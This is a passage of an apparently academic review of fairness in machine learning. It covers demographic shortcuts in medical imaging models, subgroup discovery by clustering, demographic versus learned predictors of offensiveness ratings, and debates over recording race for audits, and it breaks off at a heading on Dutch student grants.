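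The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, yet Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest that unfairness can have other causes, such as a condition looking different in some patients or labels varying in quality. That is plausible, but the correlation for acne, 0.18, is only slightly below the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for fluid. The test also detects only whether fairness depends on encoding and doesn't measure how much harm results.

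### What a model recognizes when it predicts race

To test whether their heart-ultrasound models predicted race from other characteristics, Duffy and colleagues changed the mix of patients in the training set. In one version, half the White patients and half the others were men. In the most extreme version, all the White patients were men and all the others were women, so a model could predict race by recognizing sex. The researchers did the same with age. Across these experiments, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the highest values were close to the model's AUROC for sex or age. Varying the racial mix hardly affected the AUROC for sex (0.81 to 0.83) or age (0.80 to 0.84).

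The experiment shows that a model can use sex to predict race, but sex explains little in the original data from the Los Angeles hospital, where men made up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients. Balancing the sexes lowered the AUROC for identifying White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. Differences in disease are a more likely explanation. Heart failure appeared in 53% of the records for Black patients and 44% of those for White patients. A simple model that used only the patients' diagnoses identified White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the model that used this hospital's videos.

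This explanation works less well for X-rays, where diagnoses alone predicted race much less accurately than the images did. Gichoya and colleagues also found that a model could still recognize race among patients of similar body-mass index, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. In mammograms, breast density and age together predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical factors in how hospitals take X-rays affect how well AI recognizes race, and that reducing their influence also made AI less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. One major factor is the view, the position from which the machine takes the image. Suppose 60% of group A's X-rays and 40% of group B's use the view common for patients who cannot stand. The view alone would then identify group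 with an AUROC of 0.60. Because that view would also be a sign of serious illness, a model could learn a correlation between group and disease that depends on one hospital's routines.

If such factors are responsible, developers may be able to remove a shortcut without targeting race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained models on frontal X-rays from MIMIC and tested them on CheXpert. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUROC for diagnosis, which fell from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but lowered the AUROC for diagnosis to 0.696.

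The researchers conclude that cropping reduces racial encoding. But on MIMIC, cropping barely changed the AUROC for race, which was 0.639 before and 0.641 after. They used CheXpert only for testing, so the race classifier must have learned from MIMIC. The lower score on CheXpert could therefore mean that the signs of race it had learned were less useful at the new hospital, not that the representation contained less information about race.

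### How easily a model can tell groups apart

A model can use group membership as a shortcut only if its inputs reveal that membership. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how easily groups can be told apart, which they call subgroup separability, by training classifiers to predict group directly from medical images. The AUROC was 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs, 0.72 for sex in skin images, about 0.94 for race in chest X-rays and up to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

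Separability affects what happens when the training labels are wrong for one group. For an image X and a disease label Y, a model's prediction combines the risks in groups A and B, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each:

P(Y | X) = P(A | X) × P(Y | X, A) + P(B | X) × P(Y | X, B).

Suppose a shadow on an X-ray means a 60% risk of disease in both group A and group B, but doctors miss the disease in a quarter of the sick patients in group B. Among patients with a shadow, the labels then show disease in 60% of group A and 45% of group B. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn both figures and, with a threshold of 50%, flag the shadow only in group A. If it can't tell them apart and the groups are the same size, it will learn the average, 52.5%, and flag the shadow in both, because the correct labels from group A make up for the errors in group B.

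Low separability does not always protect patients in this way. If doctors missed half of the sick patients in group B, the average would fall to 45% and the model would stop flagging the shadow in either group. Comparing the groups would not reveal the problem, because the model would miss the disease equally often in both.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. For each, they relabeled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy in the training data, then tested the models against the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Where it was higher, accuracy fell mainly in the mislabeled group. Models trained on the false labels also encoded group more strongly where separability was higher, but the researchers found no significant relationship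 for models trained on the original labels. This suggests that biased labels can lead a model to encode group, although 11 combinations are too few to rule out a weaker relationship in the other models.

Wrong labels are only one source of bias. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, distinguish three types:

- **Presentation disparities:** the disease looks different in each group. For example, one region may refer patients for an ultrasound at a later stage of their illness than another.
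- **Prevalence disparities:** the disease is more common in one group, for instance because its members have worse access to health care.
- **Annotation disparities:** the labels are less accurate for one group. This could happen if a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and handles some languages better than others.

Different causes can produce the same data. If group B has fewer diagnoses of a disease, the disease may be rarer in that group or doctors may be missing it. A model should use group membership in the first case but not in the second, and the training data alone may not show which case applies. Jones and Glocker argue that every method of correcting bias therefore relies on assumptions about its causes, including ethical judgments about which differences a model should preserve.

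Jones and colleagues tested whether removing demographic information helps with each of three types of bias, which they created by dropping some of one group's cases, altering its images or changing its labels. They had already proved that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data resemble the training data, so they trained models on biased data and tested them on data without the added bias. Where separability was high, adversarial removal made predictions more accurate for the disadvantaged group and left accuracy about the same for the other group, averaged over the three types. Where separability was low, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

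Removal helped mainly with presentation disparities and did little for the other two types, even when separability was high. The harm at low separability may again occur because signs of group are entangled with signs of disease. An important limitation is that the researchers treated the original datasets as unbiased. They point out that a realistic test is difficult because anyone with unbiased data could simply train on it.

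### Partial removal and excess encoding

These findings are compatible with the argument that accurate prediction requires some demographic encoding. That argument concerns differences between groups that persist where doctors use the model, whereas a shortcut depends on a difference that disappears or changes. Even *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which recommends models with less encoding, accepts that removing all reliance on sex would be wrong for breast cancer. It says a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect.

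It is still unclear why adversarial training, which aims to remove all demographic encoding, so often seems to help. The reason may be that the removal is incomplete, as Parikh and colleagues suspect it was in earlier studies. Removing only some of the excess encoding may prevent shortcuts while keeping the information that accurate diagnosis needs, whereas complete removal would eliminate both.

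Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training narrowed the gaps in error rates but left sex easy to recover. The 2024 study of MIMIC models used the same kind of adversarial training, so the models that seemed successful may also have kept much of the demographic information, and the study's linear probe could have missed some of it.

With marginal invariance, the more effective removal method, the medium setting worked better than the strongest for enlarged hearts, as it had for edema. The equalized-odds gap was 0.01 at the medium setting and 0.05 at the strongest.

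In the same experiments, however, the AUROC for recovering sex fell from 0.98 to 0.69 at the weakest setting for edema, while the equalized-odds gap only fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Adversarial training left much more of the information recoverable but produced a smaller gap. So the amount of recoverable information does not determine the gap. How much of it the model uses in its prediction may matter more, which would also explain why Brown and colleagues found very different levels of fairness among models that encoded age equally well.

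The benefit may also have little to do with demographic information in particular. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and otherwise distorted chest X-rays before training, without using demographic labels. Their models encoded less about demographics, and differences in error rates shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Distortion makes many superficial patterns less reliable, including ones unrelated to demographics, so the narrower gaps could come from better training in general. Parikh and colleagues compressed an edema model's representation without trying to remove information about sex, and the AUROC for recovering sex still fell from 0.96 to between 0.55 and 0.80. The AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, although they ran this experiment with just one random start.

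To better test the partial-removal explanation, researchers could train models at one hospital with many levels of removal, from none to nearly complete, and measure the remaining demographic encoding with several kinds of probe. They could then compare the models' errors at hospitals where the differences in prevalence between groups match those in the training data and at hospitals where they don't. If Parikh and colleagues are right, models with an intermediate amount of encoding should do best overall, and nearly complete removal should reduce accuracy wherever prevalence differs substantially between groups.

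The test would also need control models whose training compresses or distorts the images to a similar degree without targeting any demographic attribute. If these controls had equally small gaps, the benefit would probably come from simpler representations in general. Race would be the hardest to study this way, because only two of the six X-ray collections in the 2024 study record it.

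## Learned groups and demographic groups compared

The studies of shortcuts mostly compared error rates between groups that hospitals had recorded, such as men and women. But a model may fail on a group that nobody recorded, such as patients with pacemakers. Subgroup discovery looks for such groups by clustering images that a neural network represents similarly. Some researchers argue that these learned subgroups reveal more of a model's failures than demographic groups do, and others use them to train fairer models. A similar dispute concerns models that predict how a person will judge a comment, which can use the person's demographics or a description learned from their earlier answers.

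### How subgroup discovery works

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe the usual steps:

1. A neural network, either the model under examination or a different one, computes a representation of each image.
2. Some methods then shorten the representations, for example with principal component analysis.
3. An algorithm divides the images into clusters with similar representations.
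4. The researchers measure how well the model performs in each cluster and examine the worst ones.

The most common clustering algorithm is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the images as points in several overlapping clouds. It starts with a guess about where the clouds are and calculates how likely each image is to belong to each cloud. It then moves and reshapes the clouds to fit the images better, and repeats both steps until the clouds barely change. Finally, it assigns each image to its most likely cloud. Researchers can choose the number of clouds or use a rule such as the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes every additional cloud.

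Olesen and colleagues used this approach to investigate why models detect a collapsed lung more accurately in one sex than the other, even when the training data contain equal numbers of men and women. They clustered the X-rays of sick and healthy patients separately, using the disease model's representation. The clusters where the model performed best and worst contained different proportions of patients with chest drains, which suggested that the model was relying on drains as a sign of disease.

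They then tested this idea using other researchers' labels for drains. The model gave higher scores to X-rays with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The model's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in the original test data, but not after the researchers balanced the proportion of drains. Drains are therefore a good explanation for much of the gap, though some of it may remain.

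The method also pointed to a shortcut that was new to the researchers. The model had apparently learned to associate cables from heart monitors with atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without atelectasis, the cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays the team checked from the worst cluster, but in only 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% for the worst cluster and 99% for the best.

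In the collapsed lung case, the team used recorded sex to find a gap and the clusters to find a possible reason for it. They tested that explanation separately, so the conclusion does not depend on whether the clusters were the right way to divide the patients.

### Fifteen learned groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, make the stronger claim that learned groups expose larger gaps in performance than recorded groups do. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a version of CheXpert with unusually detailed patient records, and tested it on 22,281 images. To form the groups, they combined the model's predictions with representations from CLIP, a general-purpose network not trained specifically on medical images. They fitted 15 clusters to a separate set of images and assigned each test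 image to one of them. The clustering used neither demographic labels nor diagnoses.

| | Learned groups | All recorded groups | Sex, age and race only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 | 1,164 to 13,134 |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| True positive rate | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.60 |

The recorded groups include patients with particular diagnoses and images taken from particular angles, as well as demographic groups. The paper's abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy among the learned groups, but its detailed results give 0.92.

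The learned groups mostly reflected how the hospital had taken the X-rays. They rarely mixed frontal views with side views, or images taken from the front with images taken from the back. Sex had a mild association with five of the 15 groups. Pacific Islander was the only ethnic category with a notable association, in one group. Several groups matched nothing in the records.

The representations came from CLIP, a general-purpose network that could be expected to separate front views from side views, so this result does not show that the disease model itself is insensitive to demographics. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracies was similar but the groups were different. Four were now associated with lung diseases, where none had been before, and one consisted largely of older patients. What a learned group represents therefore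 depends on which network supplies the representations.

### How much of the gap is built in

The learned groups would have differed in accuracy even if the model had no hidden flaws, because the method sorts images partly by the model's own predictions. The chance that an image belongs to a group is proportional to

(size of group) × (fit of the image's appearance) × (fit of the model's prediction)^γ,

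where γ controls how much the prediction counts. Suppose an image's appearance fits two groups of equal size equally well, but the model's prediction for it is twice as typical of group 1 as of group 2. With γ = 1, the image is twice as likely to belong to group 1. With γ = 10, it is 1,024 times as likely.

In an earlier paper on the same method, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) varied this weight, γ, and found that the gaps in accuracy widened as it increased. For chest X-rays they chose a γ of 10, just below the point where the groups began to lose coherence.

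Sorting patients by prediction separates clear cases from uncertain ones, and even a good model makes more mistakes on uncertain cases. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk and 900 patients a 10% risk, and that both figures are correct. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies 60 of the 100 and 810 of the 900 correctly, so its accuracy is 60% in the high-risk group, 90% in the low-risk group and 87% overall. The real model's overall accuracy was also 87%, and its accuracy in the learned groups ranged from 61% to 92%.

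The worst learned group closely resembles the high-risk group in this example. The model flagged almost everyone in it, and about 61% of them had enlarged hearts, so the model's accuracy for the group was 61%. Bissoto and colleagues describe the model's confidence in this group as inflated. It may be, but a model that correctly gave everyone in the group a 61% risk would have had the same accuracy.

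Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in prevalence cannot fully explain their results, since true positive rates and AUROCs also varied between groups. But sorting by prediction affects those measures too. In the example, the model flags every sick patient in the high-risk group and none in the low-risk group. Its AUROC is 0.68 for all patients together but 0.5 within each group, because everyone in a group has the same score.

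Accuracies below 50% are harder to explain this way, since a model with correct risk estimates and a 50% threshold is right at least half the time in any group defined by its scores. In their 2025 study of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which accuracy was 5%. The model's predictions were clearly flawed there, but its scores may just have been too high for the threshold, and sorting the images by score alone would also have revealed that.

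Group size also affects the comparison. If all 15 learned groups had contained only 223 images, as the smallest did, and had the same true accuracy of 87%, chance would typically have produced a difference of about eight percentage points between the best and the worst. Most were larger, so chance explains only a small part of the 31-point range. The recorded groups are mostly large and overlap heavily. X-rays taken from the front make up 72% of the test set, so accuracy on them cannot differ much from the overall average. Small groups defined by several recorded attributes at once, such as women over 60 with fluid in the lungs, would have been a fairer comparison.

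A suitable baseline would hold group size and the model's scores constant. Researchers could sort the test images into narrow bands by score, randomly swap group labels among the images within each band, and recalculate the range of accuracies. Repeating this many times would show how wide a range to expect from the model's uncertainty and chance alone. If accuracy varied more widely across the real groups, the clustering would have separated out patients whose actual risk differs from what the model's scores imply, such as a 60% risk that comes true only 40% of the time. Running the same test on combinations of recorded attributes, with a similar number of groups of similar sizes, would show which kind of grouping reveals more of these failures.

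There is better evidence that the method can find a strong shortcut. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays, making both markings more common among sick patients in the training data. Without any information about the markings, the method separated the test images into the four possible combinations, which revealed the differences in accuracy that the markings had caused.

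Pacemakers are a more realistic example. They were common in one of the learned groups where the model performed worst, so the researchers retrained the model to reduce its errors in that group. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers. This is encouraging because the training used no pacemaker labels. But the test included only 200 such X-rays, so the improvement may amount to a few more correct predictions.

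### Training for equality across clusters

If learned groups capture where a model fails, making the model perform equally well across them might also help demographic groups. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Beyond Demographics* with six existing training methods. They trained models with each method, first using demographic labels and then using labels for appearance-based clusters. The data were 9,948 images of skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection, a second set of skin images labeled by skin type, and 5,152 mammograms.

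The table shows how well the models performed across demographic groups, averaged over seven ways of dividing the patients by sex, age or skin type. Each arrow goes from training with demographic labels to training with clusters.

| Training method | AUROC in the worst group | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 0.834 → 0.842 | 0.091 → 0.084 |
| FIS | 0.821 → 0.827 | 0.102 → 0.097 |
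| FaMI | 0.811 → 0.811 | 0.095 → 0.106 |
| FEBS | 0.825 → 0.837 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.808 → 0.813 | 0.101 → 0.096 |
| FairDi | 0.851 → 0.869 | 0.082 → 0.067 |

Clusters narrowed the demographic gap for five of the six methods, but only FairDi's improvement was sizable. SWAD is a general technique for helping models perform well on new data, so it is unclear why the choice of groups should affect it much, but its gap narrowed by 0.006, more than the gaps for FIS, FEBS and FairCLIP-OT. The averages also depend heavily on HAM10000, which accounts for five of the seven ways of dividing patients. Its test set has only about 1,000 images, and one division splits them into eight groups by sex and age.

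Masroor and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. Suppose each demographic group is made up of whole clusters, so that every cluster lies either entirely inside the group or entirely outside it. The group's average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, is then a weighted average of the losses in its clusters:

L(G) = Σ (|C_k| / |G|) × R_k ≤ max R_k,

where |G| is the size of the group, |C_k| is the size of cluster k, R_k is the average loss in that cluster, and the sum covers the clusters in the group. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so reducing the loss in the worst cluster lowers the limit for every demographic group.

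The proof is correct, but its assumption does not hold for these data. If it did, every cluster would contain only men or only women. In HAM10000, the more common sex made up 51% to 70% of each cluster, and the more common of two age bands made up 55% to 79%. Masroor and colleagues report that the clusters align only weakly with demographic groups and present this as evidence that the clusters capture visual structure instead, but the lemma can explain less when the alignment is weaker.

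When clusters cut across demographic groups, equal performance between clusters is compatible with very unequal performance between groups. Suppose there are two clusters, each with 50 women and 50 men, and the model makes ten errors in each. The clusters have the same error rate of 10%. If all 20 errors affect women, the error rate is 20% for women and zero for men, even though the worst cluster has an error rate of only 10%. Without the assumption, the most that follows is

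L(G) ≤ (average loss over all patients) / (group's share of patients).

This limit does not depend on the clusters, and it is very loose for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of patients could have 20 times the average loss. Even if the assumption were true, the lemma would only limit how high each group's loss could be, so the model could still perform much better for one group than for another.

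The improvements therefore need another explanation. The share of malignant lesions in the HAM10000 clusters ranged from 0% to 66%, and predictions were generally less reliable where malignancy was more common. Training that focuses on the worst cluster gives more weight to these difficult lesions, which might help patients of both sexes and all ages. Clustering also avoids the tiny groups that result from dividing patients by several attributes at once. Repeating the experiment with random groups of the same sizes would show whether grouping by appearance matters or whether almost any moderately large groups would work as well.

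The number of clusters affected the results. For HAM10000, the Bayesian information criterion selected seven, which worked better than three, five or nine for most ways of dividing the patients. The criterion does not take demographic fairness into account, so the researchers did not choose seven to make the results look better. But the criterion selected between five and ten clusters for other networks' representations, and two of those networks, CLIP and DINOv2, led to lower AUROCs in the worst groups and larger gaps. Masroor and colleagues say the clustering step needs to become more stable before others can reliably reproduce their results.

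### Predicting how people judge a comment

Demographic and learned descriptions are also alternative ways to predict people's judgments. People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and training a model on the majority's answer discards the minority's. To predict a particular person's answer, a model can use that person's demographics or learn from their previous answers.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares value profiles with demographics as ways to predict a person's ratings. A language model read some of a person's earlier ratings and listed values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this value profile to predict how the same person would rate new items. The researchers trained other versions of the second model with demographics or with the earlier ratings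 themselves, and tested all of them on people who were not in the training data.

The table gives prediction accuracy on three datasets: OpinionQA, a survey of political and social opinions in the United States; a collection of comments rated for hate speech; and DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for toxicity.

| Information about the person | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
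| None | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All recorded demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| One earlier rating | 53.9% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Up to 16 earlier ratings | 61.4% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Demographics and value profile | 62.4% | 75.0% | 75.4% |

Demographics barely helped predict judgments of hate speech or toxicity, whereas value profiles raised accuracy by about four percentage points. On OpinionQA, demographics did slightly better than value profiles, but mainly because they included political views. Political ideology alone gave an accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 52.5% for race alone and 52.1% for sex alone, both barely better than no information.

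Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters, each with a shared value profile. For hate speech, four clusters gave an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for the best single demographic question, which asked how important religion was. For OpinionQA, four clusters gave 60.1%, slightly better than political ideology. These clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's stated ideology. For DICES, four clusters gave 76.4%, and each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. Clustering therefore recovered a familiar category when that category explained people's answers, and otherwise divided people differently.

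The profiles have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the person's own answers to similar questions. For hate speech and toxicity, even a single earlier rating was more useful than all the recorded demographics. For OpinionQA, a model needed between 8 and 16 ratings to do as well as it did with demographics. Profiles are also useless for someone who has not rated anything yet, while demographic information may already be available.

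### When a person's demographics do help

Three studies from 2026 found that demographics can improve such predictions under certain conditions. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) used about 50,000 comments rated for hate speech by 11,143 people. The study split the data randomly 1,400 times, each time testing on new comments and new people and measuring how much demographics improved the AUROC.

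Demographics tended to help more when raters disagreed less in the training data (r = −0.32 between disagreement and improvement) and when they disagreed more in the test data (r = 0.26). This makes sense because consistent training ratings make patterns easier to learn, and demographics can only explain disagreement where some exists. When the researchers removed ratings of "unclear", most of the disagreement disappeared, and disagreement in the test data was no longer correlated with improvement (r = 0.01).

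Even in favorable conditions, demographics helped only modestly, in one example raising the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.660. Randomly reassigning the demographics among people lowered it to 0.645, so the improvement depended on matching each person with the right demographics. In an unfavorable example, the AUROC was 0.92 with or without demographics. Cai and Zafarani therefore designed a model that adjusts its prediction for demographics mainly when the prediction from the text alone is uncertain. With one language model, this raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.757 on a smaller dataset with 262 raters, but only from 0.871 to 0.874 on the large one.

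Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report much larger improvements. They combined attributes such as education, age, politics, gender and race into one learned representation. Training moved people closer together in this representation if they gave the same ratings and further apart if they disagreed. The model starts from human-defined categories but learns which combinations matter, so it is a compromise between the two approaches. Its F1 score for hate speech, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text.

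Most of that difference seems to come from an unusually weak text-only model. When the researchers used BERT, a different language model, to represent the text, the scores were 0.708 with demographics and 0.698 without. A third language model gave 0.710 and 0.702. The advantage of including demographics was somewhat larger for toxic comments, at 0.03 to 0.04 with these two models.

The test may also reward a model for recognizing individual raters. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the test comments separate from the training comments, but not the people who rated them. All but one of the 2,263 people in the hate speech test data also appeared in the training data. A combination of age, education, income, politics and other attributes may fit only a few people, so the model could have learned their personal habits instead of what their demographic group has in common.

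In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why demographics can help to predict a group's overall response yet hardly help to predict an individual's. Suppose 56% of group A and 44% of group B find a comment offensive. Someone who knows a person's group can guess that person's answer with 56% accuracy, only slightly better than a coin toss. But someone who ignores group will estimate 50% for both groups, which is wrong by six percentage points for each. Asking more people averages out individual differences but does not correct this error.

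Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Across DICES and two other datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same item. The researchers had nine language models predict each person's judgment, with and without instructions to consider the person's demographics. For individuals, balanced accuracy was 0.588 with demographics and 0.587 without. When the researchers averaged the predictions within each demographic group, including demographics reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.235. When they averaged across all raters, it reduced the error from 0.191 to 0.128.

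Surprisingly, the largest improvement was for all raters together, where differences between groups should partly cancel out. A model that sees only the comment is likely to give similar answers for everyone, so its average answer may be close to 0% or 100%. Describing a different person each time varies the answers and could bring the average closer to the truth, even if the descriptions were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the models overestimated agreement. Without demographics, the models predicted that 37.1% of the items would draw objections from fewer than 10% of people. With demographics, they predicted this for 25.6% of the items, and the actual figure was 16.8%. Randomly reassigning the demographics, as Cai and Zafarani did, would show how much of the improvement depends on accurate descriptions.

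### Choosing between learned and demographic groups

Learned groups most clearly outperform demographic ones when they use relevant evidence about a person that the demographic categories lack. Someone's earlier ratings are good evidence of what they find offensive, while their race or sex is not. The chest X-ray clusters had no comparable advantage because they came from the same images that the disease model used. It is still unclear whether they provide any information beyond the model's own uncertainty.

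In assessing the fairness of medical models, learned groups are more useful as an addition to demographic groups than as a substitute for them. They can suggest causes that nobody thought to record, such as cables or pacemakers, which researchers can then test, but they may miss a gap that demographic records reveal. Bissoto and colleagues found that their model detected 60% of enlarged hearts among Black patients, compared with 47% among all patients, but also raised more false alarms among Black patients. No learned group was strongly associated with Black patients, so an audit that used only learned groups would probably have missed these differences.

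## Whether fairness can be assessed without human-defined categories

An audit that compares only learned groups can miss a large demographic gap. Suppose an algorithm divides 1,000 people into two clusters of 500, each containing 100 people from group B and 400 from group W. If a model is wrong for 30% of group B and 10% of group W in both clusters, each cluster has an error rate of 14%, and comparing the clusters shows no difference.

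| | Group B | Group W | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 30 errors in 100 people | 40 errors in 400 people | 70 in 500 (14%) |
| Cluster 2 | 30 errors in 100 people | 40 errors in 400 people | 70 in 500 (14%) |
| Both clusters | 60 in 200 (30%) | 80 in 800 (10%) | 140 in 1,000 (14%) |

The two clusters have the same error rate, so an audit by cluster finds no disparity, even though the groups' error rates differ by 20 percentage points.

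The opposite can also happen. Suppose the model still makes 140 errors, but 125 of them are in cluster 1 and 15 in cluster 2, and within each cluster it makes errors equally often for both groups. The error rate is then 14% for both group B and group W, so an audit by group finds no disparity, even though the rate is 25% in cluster 1 and 3% in cluster 2.

Learned groups therefore don't reliably reveal the same problems as demographic groups. Researchers who want to avoid human-defined categories usually give other reasons: using the categories may do harm, other groups may matter more, or demographic records may not exist.

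### A dilemma about recording race

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes argue that designers do harm whether or not they record race. A system that ignores race learns from data shaped by racial inequality and will probably reproduce it. A system that records race, even to make outcomes more equal, treats a ranked social status as a fact about the person and so helps keep the ranking in place. Someone could later use those records to discriminate.

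Their proposed way out depends on an account of how racial categories persist. Institutions assign people to races and sort them into different neighborhoods, schools and jobs, where they have unequal opportunities. The resulting inequalities then appear to confirm the categories. Benthall and Haynes suggest looking for the segregated groups directly:

1. Describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
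2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighborhood, and normalize the totals so that neighborhoods of different sizes are comparable.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods.
4. Score each person on this combination, and divide people into groups with a cutoff.

Developers would then apply an ordinary fairness method to these groups, as if they were recorded races.

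Designers who grouped people by a combination of features could avoid the official list of races, but they would still have to choose the features and set the cutoff between groups. Suppose 80% of the people in one neighborhood have darker skin and 70% have low incomes, compared with 10% and 20% in another, and half the people in each were born abroad. The weighted combination that best separates the neighborhoods gives skin color a weight of 0.81, income 0.58 and birthplace zero. Someone with darker skin and a low income scores 1.39, someone with only darker skin 0.81, and someone with only a low income 0.58. A cutoff of 0.7 divides people by skin color alone. Lowering it to 0.5 adds lighter-skinned people with low incomes to the first group, while raising it to 1.0 removes darker-skinned people with higher incomes.

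A second version uses social ties instead of neighborhoods. It adds together the features of each pair of people who know each other, and finds the combination that varies most between pairs. To measure how segregated the resulting groups are, Benthall and Haynes suggest the assortativity coefficient,

r = (w − e) / (1 − e),

where w is the share of ties that connect members of the same group and e is the share that would do so if people formed ties regardless of group. If 90% of ties are within groups and chance would produce 50%, r is 0.8.

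Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested either version. They acknowledge that the components might not match any recognizable racial category, in which case critics could say that the system does not address racial inequality. Such a mismatch seems a real possibility, because neighborhoods may differ more in wealth than in anything else. Benthall and Haynes add that an unfamiliar component could also be a discovery, a form of segregation not yet recognized in politics. To find out whether the components capture race, they would compare them with recorded racial labels. Researchers would therefore still need those labels to check that the system works, even if its everyday operation did not use race.

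### Groups outside the usual list

Other researchers object mainly to relying on race and gender categories alone. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% used legally protected characteristics as group labels, 19% used socioeconomic factors, 14% used clinical factors, and 5% used factors related to the health system or institution. A study that groups patients only by protected characteristics could miss those who are at risk because of where or how they receive care. In three case studies at Stanford Health Care, the researchers found that consulting the people affected by an AI system helped identify vulnerable groups specific to that system.

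The people a model assesses can also help define the groups. In *Constructing categories*, Belitz and colleagues (2023) propose surveying and interviewing people who will use educational software to learn which identities matter to them, then checking the model's performance for each identity. A related study tested four models that detect boredom, confusion, concentration and frustration in students using a math program. The researchers asked students to describe themselves in their own words and formed categories from the answers. Some categories matched familiar demographics. The confusion detector worked better for boys than for girls, and worse for West African students. Other categories were new. Three of the four detectors showed bias related to how students saw themselves as learners, and the confusion detector also showed bias related to how they described their manner with other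 people. The researchers found no bias related to students' sense of competence.

This approach found both kinds of gap because it added categories without discarding the old ones. It also produced groups that the students would recognize, while clustering a network's representations may not. But it takes more work than either alternative, and someone still has to sort the free-text answers into categories.

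The best category may depend on the purpose of the audit. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, give the example of a model that detects toxic comments. If it performs badly on a particular dialect, dialect may describe the failure more accurately than race does. But a legal audit may have to establish whether the model disadvantages a protected group, which requires the group's legal definition.

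### Why discrimination audits need the category

An audit that leaves out race may find that some job applicants do worse than others, but auditors will have difficulty showing that race is the reason. People who discriminate act on the race they perceive, and the audit has no record of it.

Assessing fairness can require data on a category even when the decision rule does not mention it. The COMPAS software, which predicts reoffending, did not use race as an input, but journalists found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. They could find this only because a sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race. In a 2012 pensions case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a rule that treated part-time workers differently. Without figures on sex, the rule would have appeared to concern only working hours, but the court found that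 it indirectly discriminated against women because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women.

A dataset can record a category without treating it as a natural fact about a person. Benthall and Haynes recommend that any dataset with racial labels also state who assigned each label, when, and in what circumstances. This would let an auditor distinguish perceived race from self-reported race. The auditor may also need finer detail than the category provides. Benthall and Haynes cite evidence that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people more favorably than darker-skinned ones, a difference that a comparison of Black and White people would miss.

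The case for using racial labels is stronger in an audit than in a system that makes decisions, because an auditor can use the labels to measure a gap between racial groups without giving them to the model. The records could still reinforce the category, or someone could misuse them, but without them such a gap may go unnoticed for years.

### An audit of Dutch student grants
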